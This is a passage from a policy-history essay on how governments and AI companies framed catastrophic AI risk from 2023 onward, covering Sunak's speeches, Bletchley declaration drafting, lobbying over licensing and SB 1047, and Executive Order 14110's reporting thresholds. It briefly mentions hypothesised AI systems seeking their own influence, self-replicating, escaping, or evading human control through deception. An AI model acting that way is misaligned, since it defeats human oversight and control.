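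Sunak was vaguer on 12 June. His *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023) said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all", without saying what those were. The extinction statement was 13 days old, and Demis Hassabis, who had signed it, was at the event. When somebody asked Sunak whether he believed there was an existential risk, he talked about jobs and misuse, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. He also mentioned "capability overhang", by which he meant that a system can do things its makers did not foresee. He later said that the company heads had alarmed him less than three weeks before the speech. The ridicule explanation predicts this combination of private worry and public reticence, but a prime minister courting investors also had a commercial reason to change the subject.

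In July Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to arrange the Council's first debate on AI. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, relied on others' authority in much the same way, saying that AI's "creators themselves have warned" of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and the only company representative in the room, was more restrained. He spoke of biological weapons, unpredictable systems and the power of a few firms, but did not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential".

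Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was much blunter. He said that AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction" in both the near and the long term, because nobody had found a way to stop it exploiting human weaknesses. But he was an invited expert giving his personal view, not the Chinese government's.

The governments were more careful. None of the Security Council's five permanent members used the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic", not even Britain, whose foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. He came closest when he said that AI could help states or terrorists in a "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction". The Chinese ambassador wanted to keep the technology from running away "like a wild horse" and to make sure people could press a pause button, which fairly clearly describes a concern about losing control. Mozambique's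 deputy foreign minister did say "existential risk", but only in saying that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence of such a risk emerged.

In her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in full to the European Parliament and credited it to "leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023). In 2017 the Parliament had left a warning about the survival of the species out of its own resolution. She could deliver a starker warning to the same chamber because someone else had written it. She introduced it as evidence of "very real threats", gave no view of how likely extinction was, and moved on to the AI Act.

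### October in London

The British government published a discussion paper on frontier AI on 25 October. According to City AM's *No10*, officials used the word "existential" themselves, though cautiously, writing that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future systems could pose an existential threat if people misused them or failed to control them. Experts in the Government Office for Science thought this "highly unlikely", since such a system would have to outpace safeguards and avoid being switched off.

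The next day, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak finally said what the extreme risks were. The worst and least likely was that people could "lose control of AI completely" through what he called "super intelligence". He then read out the extinction statement and credited it to hundreds of the world's leading experts. He went on to say that nobody needed to be "losing sleep" over this, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

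Sunak's reason for acting anyway was that "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". He cited these company heads last, after the scientists. He also presented discussing the risks as a matter of honesty, saying that the easy speech would have been about opportunities but the right one had to address people's fears. He was suggesting that a leader who kept silent about AI catastrophe would look evasive, though officials had long had reason to think that talking about it would make them look silly.

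News reports dropped Sunak's careful attribution. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) presented the statement's main claim as Sunak's own. This was only a little unfair, since he had told leaders to take the warning seriously and act on it.

### Harris and the other meaning of "existential"

Kamala Harris gave *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit. She cited no scientist or company head. She described cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions", and said people often called these existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. Both examples involve people misusing AI, and she did not mention a system escaping human control,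 which had worried Hinton and Bengio most.

She said these threats were "without question" profound. But she also asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to be imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

Harris was deliberately answering one side of an argument. In a background note on the speech, the White House said it knew that many voices wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the speech as arguably a more diplomatic version of the critics' case against the summit. Harris accepted the fear of extinction, which Boris Johnson had mocked at the United Nations in 2019, but she stretched the word "existential"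 to cover so much that nobody could use it to rank one danger above another.

### What the negotiators changed

In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported for Bloomberg on a draft declaration, dated 16 October, that Britain had circulated to the summit's guests. Comparing the draft with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) shows how two weeks of diplomacy changed the language.

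| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Importance of misuse and loss of control | "the most significant of these risks" | "substantial risks" that "may arise" |
| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
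| Systems whose makers have special duties | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |

The negotiators kept "catastrophic" and removed "dangerous". The largest loss is in the fourth row, where they took out the plainest account of how a machine might cause a disaster. The draft described an AI system that might pursue power for itself, and any reader would understand why that was alarming. The final text refers only to "issues of control", which someone new to the subject could take for a problem like faulty brakes.

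The final text does not contain the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence". The draft passages that Bloomberg quoted do not contain them either, so Britain may never have asked for them.

It is unclear who wanted the milder wording. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission was keen to address advanced systems slipping out of control. Matt Clifford found little resistance to the subject in China. In Schneider's *Matt Clifford*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he recalled that the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, showed him a list of risks much like one from an effective altruism forum, including systems that copy themselves. But researchers do not draft communiqués, and Chinese diplomats may have been warier.

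Clifford said the British team had expected from the start that any truly global agreement would be "thin". He thought even this one had depended on timing, because in November 2023 American limits on chip exports seemed to be working and China felt far behind. He was not sure he could have got the same text the following May, when Chinese companies were more confident. If he is right, the rivalry between the great powers may have helped agreement for a few months.

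Eight of the signatories of the Bletchley declaration, including Britain, the United States, China and France, had spoken in the Security Council in July, and none of them had used the word "catastrophic" there. The declaration was thin, but in it they used the word to state their own view, without citing any expert.

Britain was franker when it wrote alone. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) lists loss of control among three dangers that participants found "particularly pressing". It also reuses the phrase from Sunak's June speech, as "the most extreme risks of all, including the potential for loss of control". However, officials published the *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023) summaries of the first day's roundtables with a notice that they were not government policy. The word "existential" does appear in the summit's published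 record, but according to CSIS it is used to reassure people that current systems "do not present an existential risk".

People who had worried about AI for years were fairly content with the Bletchley Declaration. One commenter, in a forum post titled *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, gave the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not allude to an AI takeover. The commenter was much more impressed by the list of signatories. The declaration that governments produced in Paris in 2025 did not include even the word "catastrophic".

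### How the words became usable

Officials most often protected themselves by quoting eminent people. Even after the summit, a government statement to the UK Parliament described Yoshua Bengio as one of the "Godfathers of AI", a newspaper nickname that carried more weight with the public than his post in Montreal. But officials relied on AI developers at least as much as on independent scientists. Guterres cited "creators", von der Leyen put developers first in her list, and Sunak based his argument on them. This gave the companies some influence over which dangers leaders took seriously, before anyone had discussed rules.

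The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also helped because governments already have ministries, treaties and budgets for disasters that are unlikely in any given year. A leader could place AI among them without explaining how software might kill everyone. Guterres suggested a new UN body inspired by bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and both von der Leyen and Sunak wanted a scientific panel like the one on climate change.

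Hedging made it respectable for officials to mention extinction, since they weren't predicting it. Sunak also cited uncertainty as his reason for not legislating against the risk. In the same October speech he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand".

Finally, "frontier AI" largely replaced the "superintelligence" of older warnings. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the word sounds like something from a film. Frontier models already existed, so a minister could discuss them as products and a public body could test them. But "frontier" describes a model's rank among its competitors and doesn't indicate what might go wrong.

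### Did the stigma lift?

Open mockery was rare in 2023. The Albanian ambassador to the UN mildly called people who feared for civilization "more alarmist". Russia's representative came closest to a joke. He told the Security Council that he had asked an AI whether it threatened international peace, read out the answer, and said the machine agreed with him that the connection was "somewhat artificial". But the answer had listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats.

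Elsewhere, OpenUK (2023), a body that promotes open technology, reported that Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group, thought the focus on existential threats was misguided and likely to lead to over-regulation. They and about 150 others had signed a statement in favour of open AI. Oliver Dowden, Sunak's deputy, was also reluctant to restrict it.

The stigma eased but did not vanish. As late as October, leaders who used the word "extinction" in these speeches were quoting someone else, and governments' own word was the milder "catastrophic". Some of that caution may have been honest doubt. Sunak's hedges closely match what his government's scientists had written the day before, and a prime minister who thinks a disaster very unlikely should say so.

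Even if embarrassment kept leaders quiet, it does not explain their earlier inaction well. Sunak announced the summit and turned the taskforce towards safety in June, while he was still avoiding a direct question about existential risk, so he could act without being comfortable discussing it. Officials also had respectable language before 2023. The British strategy of 2021 had promised work on "catastrophic risks" and long-term safety, but ministers had reported no progress on either.

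## Company heads ask for regulation

While company heads were warning Sunak about AI in May 2023, some of them were also asking governments to regulate it. OpenAI and Microsoft asked governments to license models that nobody had built yet. Microsoft had asked for laws on facial recognition in 2018, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had written in the Financial Times in 2020 that AI needed regulation, but both had been talking about technology already in use.

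The industry explanation predicts this kind of change in the companies' advice. The size of the change depends on what each request would have required anyone to do.

### What executives asked for

On 16 May Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee beside Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Senator John Kennedy asked all three to name a few reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license developers of models above a certain level of capability and could revoke their licences. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape, and independent audits to check the results.

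Another senator, Jon Ossoff, asked how the law should decide who needed a licence. Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but he preferred to define dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He wanted the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, with more freedom for start-ups and open-source projects. He also said that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today", so it would have been little burden to OpenAI at first. He was more guarded in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration". A registration scheme need not give anyone the power to refuse an applicant.

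Catastrophe came up surprisingly little at the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs, much as Sunak would four weeks later. Near the end, Marcus said they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks".

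OpenAI was much more direct six days later. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders wrote of "the possibility of existential risk" and proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how widely a developer deployed its system. They also suggested that governments could merge the leading projects, or that developers could agree to limit how fast the most advanced systems improved each year. But they thought the risks of existing systems were "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and did not need this kind of oversight.

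Microsoft published the most detailed plan, *Governing AI* (2023), on 25 May. In it, Brad Smith endorsed Altman's licensing proposal and extended it to the data centres where powerful models run. He acknowledged that computing power was an imperfect measure of what a model can do, but thought governments could start with a threshold based on it and soon move to one based on capability.

Other companies disagreed. Montgomery said the law should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and she replied "I don't think so" when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether the country needed a new agency. In June more than 1,400 people and organisations answered a request for comments from the US Commerce Department. According to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*, OpenAI and Microsoft called for a new licensing agency, while Google thought existing agencies could do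 the job. Google's submission, as quoted by Competition Policy International, called for a central body to inform each sector's regulators "rather than a 'Department of AI'". The British government had proposed something similar in its March white paper.

On 26 July, five days after seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested it might be the first true AI lobby. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) restricted membership to developers of frontier models, defined as models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, read literally, excluded every model on the market, including the founders' own.

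| Proposal in 2023 | Who would have had duties | What they would have had to do | Who would have enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, 16 May | Developers of models above a threshold | Get a licence, pass safety tests, accept independent audits | A new US agency |
| OpenAI's post, 22 May | Developers of future systems above a threshold | Accept inspections, audits and limits on deployment | An international authority, after voluntary and national steps |
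| Microsoft's blueprint, 25 May | Developers of "highly capable" models | Get a licence, give notice of large training runs, assess risks, test before release, monitor afterwards | A new US agency |
| | Operators of data centres for those models | Get a licence, meet security standards, check who their customers are | The same agency |
| | Operators of AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Build in "safety brakes" and test them regularly | Government |
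| Frontier Model Forum, 26 July | Its members | Nothing enforceable | Nobody |

### What OpenAI had asked for in Brussels

Three weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, the European Parliament was about to vote on its version of the AI Act. The draft law set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents obtained from the European Commission to show that OpenAI had tried in 2022 to keep its products out of that category.

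Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company argued, in a seven-page paper sent to officials, that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have covered systems whose output could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

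The text the Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 was much closer to what OpenAI wanted. It left out the amendment and gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Sarah Chander, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She was right, but other companies had asked for some of the same things, so the documents do not show how much OpenAI's lobbying achieved.

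OpenAI wrote the paper in Perrigo's story eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before releasing ChatGPT. It could have changed its mind by the time he testified, so the story is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it is often taken to be. A change of mind is less likely, though, given that Altman told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

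The two positions are compatible. The European rules would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling, while the licence it proposed would have applied to models it had not yet built. A company that wanted to sell its current models would have taken both positions if it sincerely feared its future ones, but also if it feared nothing and wanted to look responsible.

### Did companies keep the subject off the agenda?

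The strong form of the industry explanation, that companies kept catastrophic AI risk off the official agenda, is hard to believe of the companies that mattered most in 2023. In a 2015 blog post, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman urged governments to regulate superhuman AI, and Greg Brockman discussed artificial general intelligence with a House committee in 2018. Officials could have taken up the subject on either occasion.

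The Brussels documents are a rare look at private lobbying before ChatGPT, so they might show it if companies had been talking officials out of worrying about catastrophe. Instead, they show a company worried about compliance costs. An official told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff said they were aware of the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them. That may have reassured people, but the risks they were discussing were those of GPT-3.

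A weaker version of the strong claim is still plausible. Sunak started planning a summit when three company heads told him they were worried, so they might have had some influence earlier too. Nobody knows how governments would have responded if the same people had asked for the same meeting in 2020. But failing to raise an alarm is different from suppressing one, and most AI scientists were not raising it either.

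In its weak form, the explanation is that companies shaped which remedies officials could imagine. The Senate hearing gives this some support. Most of the discussion was about the witnesses' proposals for agencies, licences and transparency, while the pause proposed in the March open letter got only a few minutes. Altman rejected a six-month pause, even though he told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to for six months. Blumenthal agreed that the United States could not stop while its adversaries moved ahead.

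The compute threshold is a weaker example, since British officials had described one in March, two months before Altman did. Governments also regulated more slowly than the companies had publicly asked. OpenAI and Microsoft had called for a licensing agency, but neither Britain nor the United States created one in 2023.

This is likely because officials paid more attention to what companies said in private or had their own objections. The hearing offers evidence of such objections. Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would work because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise.

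### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, partly because licences keep competitors out. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI. He compared the push for AI regulation to Prohibition in the United States, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his view, the AI company heads asking for licences were the bootleggers.

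Andrew Ng made this argument in October, just before the Bletchley summit. He told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and were stirring up fears of extinction to get laws that would damage it. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

The charge is plausible on economic grounds. Much of the cost of getting a licence is the same whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand, so it weighs more on small companies. Microsoft also wanted developers to monitor models after release and keep them under human control "at all times". That would be almost impossible for developers of open models, because once they publish a model's weights, anyone can run a copy that they can neither monitor nor recall. Microsoft also rented out data centres, and its plan would have required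 powerful models to run in licensed ones, though it said developers could license their own.

In their 2023 proposals, Altman and OpenAI tried to answer this charge by exempting smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold. Marcus still worried that a badly designed scheme would burden developers so much that "only the big players can do it". The exemptions would protect small developers only while their models stayed below the threshold, and open models were improving quickly.

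Altman first asked for regulation in a 2015 blog post, when he had no AI company to protect, which counts against the charge that he was acting out of self-interest. Marcus, who often criticised OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's fear seemed sincere. Self-interest also does not explain why scientists with no stake in an AI company signed the extinction statement. The critics had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which had built its strategy around giving away its models, and Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups.

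In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 experts on AI policy, which suggest that people who studied the subject feared capture would make rules too light more than too heavy. Fifteen of the experts named agenda-setting as a way that companies influence policy. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Only the last of these resembles Ng's complaint. The interviews record what the experts believed and do not measure how much influence companies had.

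After its 2023 proposals, OpenAI did not campaign publicly against open models. When the Commerce Department asked about such models in March 2024, OpenAI (2024) replied that there were "many paths to safe and beneficial AI" and that progress relied on free market competition. This suggests that its aim in 2023 was not to get rid of open models.

### What companies did when bills arrived

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which came close to a direct test of the capture argument. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which no existing model was known to have done. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and pay for an annual outside audit. The state could have sued them if their models caused a disaster. The bill was similar to what Altman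 had asked for in 2023, except that it did not require a licence.

If the leading companies had wanted to burden smaller rivals, they would have had reason to support this bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. So did Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm, who had accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, and Altman had asked for a federal agency. But when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, he did not ask for one again. He called for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). The Washington Post reported that he also said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models, which was almost exactly what he had proposed two years before. Brad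 Smith testified at the same hearing and, in his written statement published by the committee, put winning the "AI innovation race" first among his priorities.

Companies were also trying to remove the state rules. In March 2025 Google asked the White House to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI was seeking relief from them too. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, warned against treating the industry as one bloc. Still, Congress had passed no general AI law to replace the state ones, so overriding them would have left companies with fewer rules.

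In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million. The committee advocated a single national framework in place of state laws. Its first named target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring frontier AI developers to have safety plans. Meta set up its own committees. Brockman gave his own money, which OpenAI did not control, but the donation is hard to reconcile with his signing a post that asked for an international inspectorate.

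Another possible explanation is that Altman changed his position to suit his audience. Senators wanted to hear about safety in 2023 and about beating China in 2025. If executives adapted to their audience both times, their 2023 appeals are weaker evidence that companies had changed their minds, and politicians may have influenced companies as well as the other way around.

### Strictness or subject?

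The record suggests that companies lobbied against any rule that would cost them a lot, rather than against any rule about catastrophe.

| | Voluntary or light | Strict and likely to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Testing agreements at Bletchley; California's SB 53 of 2025, which requires developers to publish safety plans. Most leading companies accepted them | SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it |
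| Other harms | Labelling of AI-generated content in the AI Act. OpenAI supported it | "High-risk" status in the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft opposed it for general-purpose models |

Companies seem to have objected to rules in proportion to how much they would cost and how soon. Although the licensing proposals of May 2023 were strict and about catastrophe, no bill was about to pass, and the licence would have applied only to future models. Microsoft stood by its request for longer than most. In September 2023 its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate subcommittee that he supported a licensing framework drawn up by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, but Congress never voted on it. In July 2026 Smith was still asking for clear rules. By then, according to Fortune (2026), the federal government had a voluntary review of new models and had used export controls against Anthropic, but had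 not published its criteria for either.

Anthropic is the main exception to the pattern. It endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. But it had earlier asked California to weaken SB 1047, especially the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei did not write that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs until legislators had removed much of that power in August 2024.

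## Executive Order 14110 and the choice of policy instruments

Only Congress could have created the licensing agency that OpenAI and Microsoft asked for in May 2023, and it did not. President Biden acted without new legislation. In July his staff obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, and on 30 October he signed an order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest models. The levers explanation holds that governments ignored catastrophic risk because nobody could name a workable measure. This explanation is hard to defend if a president could have taken these measures years earlier, and more plausible if they depended on something recent.

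### The promises of July

The seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to make sure their products were safe before release, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). Of their eight commitments, the closest to catastrophic risk was red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Company staff and outsiders would test models for misuse, harm to society and national security dangers, including biological and cyber threats, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies also agreed to look at whether a model could copy itself. Other commitments covered sharing information about risks, guarding model weights and marking AI-generated content.

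The commitments about models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and WilmerHale noted that many AI companies already did red-teaming. The companies therefore gave up little, and no agency could fine them for breaking the commitments. Still, 15 companies had signed up by June 2024, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024). In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan, who had become the White House's special adviser on AI in June 2023, said that the G7's code of conduct for AI developers drew heavily on the commitments.

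A president does not need legal authority to ask companies for promises. The Obama administration's 2016 report recommended that companies tell the government when they were close to a milestone, but no public agreement followed.

### What developers had to report

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives federal agencies a long list of tasks, on subjects from hiring discrimination to immigration for AI specialists. The parts on catastrophic risk, mostly in its fourth section, concern "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Its wording on control was plainer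 than that of the governments at Bletchley, which two days later settled for "issues of control".

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing such a model, or intending to. Companies had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
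- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether their models could help with biological weapons or software attacks, influence events through software or tools, or self-replicate, but they did not have to run any. A developer that had never tested whether its model could help make a pathogen had nothing to report on that point, except perhaps that it had not tested.

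Officials could not easily tell in advance which models were dangerous, so the order set a temporary compute threshold. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of that. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the model threshold in just under 12 days, though real clusters run well below their theoretical speed. Building one would have taken roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's best 2023 chips, and nobody was known to have that many in one place. The order was therefore aimed at models and clusters that did not exist yet, much like the licence Sam Altman had proposed.

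Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins, had a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. These models are much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them all. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a paper by the research group Epoch AI, found one model already above the lower threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained it in the first half of 2023 with about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and an American reporting duty was unlikely to reach them. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and the computation used to train such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so the rule would soon have covered many more.

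Epoch AI also noticed a gap in the lower threshold, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A general model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations could include every known protein sequence, about 7 billion of them, as a small part of its training data and still escape both thresholds. With more time, the drafters might have closed this gap, though it is hard to see how without also covering ordinary chatbots.

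### Why a law from 1950 could reach AI

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the government put its own orders first and control who gets scarce goods. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, the government used them to ration aluminium and copper during the war and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Biden's order used a more mundane power in the act, which lets agencies survey an industry and obtain information from private firms, as a Congressional Research Service note explains. A 2012 executive order had already delegated many of the act's powers to particular departments.

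To use the act, Biden had to connect AI models with national defence. His order says that the reports are needed to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and for protecting critical infrastructure. In effect he treated AI as a supply that the country would depend on, like steel, and asked its producers whether it was sound. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the arrangement permanent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added AI to the department's existing rules for surveys of industry. Developers would have reported every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, but President Trump revoked the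 order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

Critics thought this stretched the law. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned that a president who can call any industry "tangentially related to national defense" can put it under central planning, and argued that new uses of the act should require congressional approval. That is a reasonable worry about the powers to ration and commandeer, but a weaker objection to a compulsory questionnaire.

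The idea of applying the Defense Production Act to AI predated 2023. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, wrote *A DPA for the 21st Century* in 2021 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, where Buchanan had been a senior fellow. Baker argued that people wrongly saw the act as a way to nationalise industry, when it contained many separate powers, some narrow and some broad. His paper was about strengthening the American AI industry and was not a plan for safety reports, but it showed readers where to find powers that could have been used to require them.

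The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranked the legal powers a president could use without Congress and put the Defense Production Act among the most promising. It also concluded that a strong system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Company lobbying could explain why Executive Order 14110 required reports instead of licences, but so could the lack of a clear legal power to issue them. The order's mildness is therefore weak evidence for the industry explanation.

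Another part of the order relied on emergency powers. Obama had declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and Trump had used that emergency on his last full day in office in 2021 to order identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden extended this to AI by directing the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a very large model on their machines.

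### The chip controls of October 2022

The US government had already regulated AI through computing power once, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips used to train advanced AI models and of the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of that equipment, later imposed their own restrictions.

Buchanan described the origin of the controls to Gregory Allen of CSIS in December 2024. He said a few officials, including himself, Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire, had recognised that AI depended heavily on computing power and that the United States and its allies controlled the supply. They took the argument to the national security adviser and the president, who acted on it, "all before ChatGPT". The official reason was that China was using American chips to modernise its armed forces. Allen asked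 whether officials had also been thinking about frontier models in 2022. Buchanan said he had long been convinced that computing power mattered for frontier AI, but would not speak for his colleagues.

The October 2022 export controls do not fit the levers explanation well. By then the administration had staff who understood computing power, an old legal authority that applied to it, and a president willing to listen. It used that authority against Chinese developers but did not ask American developers for information until a year later. This fits the rivalry explanation better, since officials wanted to stay ahead of China and to protect the lead that American models gave them.

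By 2024 Buchanan saw no conflict between the two aims. He told Allen that "you can go faster when you go safer", and cited early railways, where safety standards reduced accidents and trains also sped up. He also described the administration's approach as "no AI regulation", which is hard to reconcile with compulsory reporting. Trump was six weeks from taking office and had promised to revoke the order, so Buchanan had good reason to make it sound harmless.

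### An institute inside the standards agency

Vice President Harris announced the American AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed the order. The administration placed it in NIST, which already had to write the red-teaming guidance. The administration therefore did not have to ask Congress for a new agency, but the institute had no power to compel anyone, because NIST sets standards and does not regulate.

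Buchanan said that companies dealt with the institute on a "100 percent voluntary basis". By the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it examine models before release. Buchanan thought companies benefited from this because the government had studied biological weapons for decades and software firms had not. He also thought officials needed outside help to understand AI because of how it was funded. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, radar and the internet, which gave the government first-hand knowledge of those technologies. Private companies paid for frontier AI, so the government no longer had that knowledge. If he is right, this also helps explain the earlier neglect, and it is a reason to require companies to report to the government, since the reports would give officials information they used to get through funding.

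### What was old and what was new

The table sets out when each main measure of 2023 could first have been adopted. The dates in the last column are estimates.

| Measure of 2023 | Kind | Legal or political means available since | What else it needed, and when that existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: voluntary commitments, July | Existing power reused | Always, since a president can ask | Several companies building frontier models and willing to sign, about 2021 |
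| Washington: reports on large models and clusters, October | Existing power reused | 1950 | A credible compute threshold, about 2020; tests for dangerous capabilities, 2022 or 2023 |
| Washington: reports on foreign customers of cloud companies, October | Existing power reused | 2015 | A credible compute threshold, about 2020 |
| Washington: AI Safety Institute, November | New body in an existing agency | 2021 at the latest, when Congress gave NIST duties on AI | Tests, people who could run them, and access to models, about 2022 |
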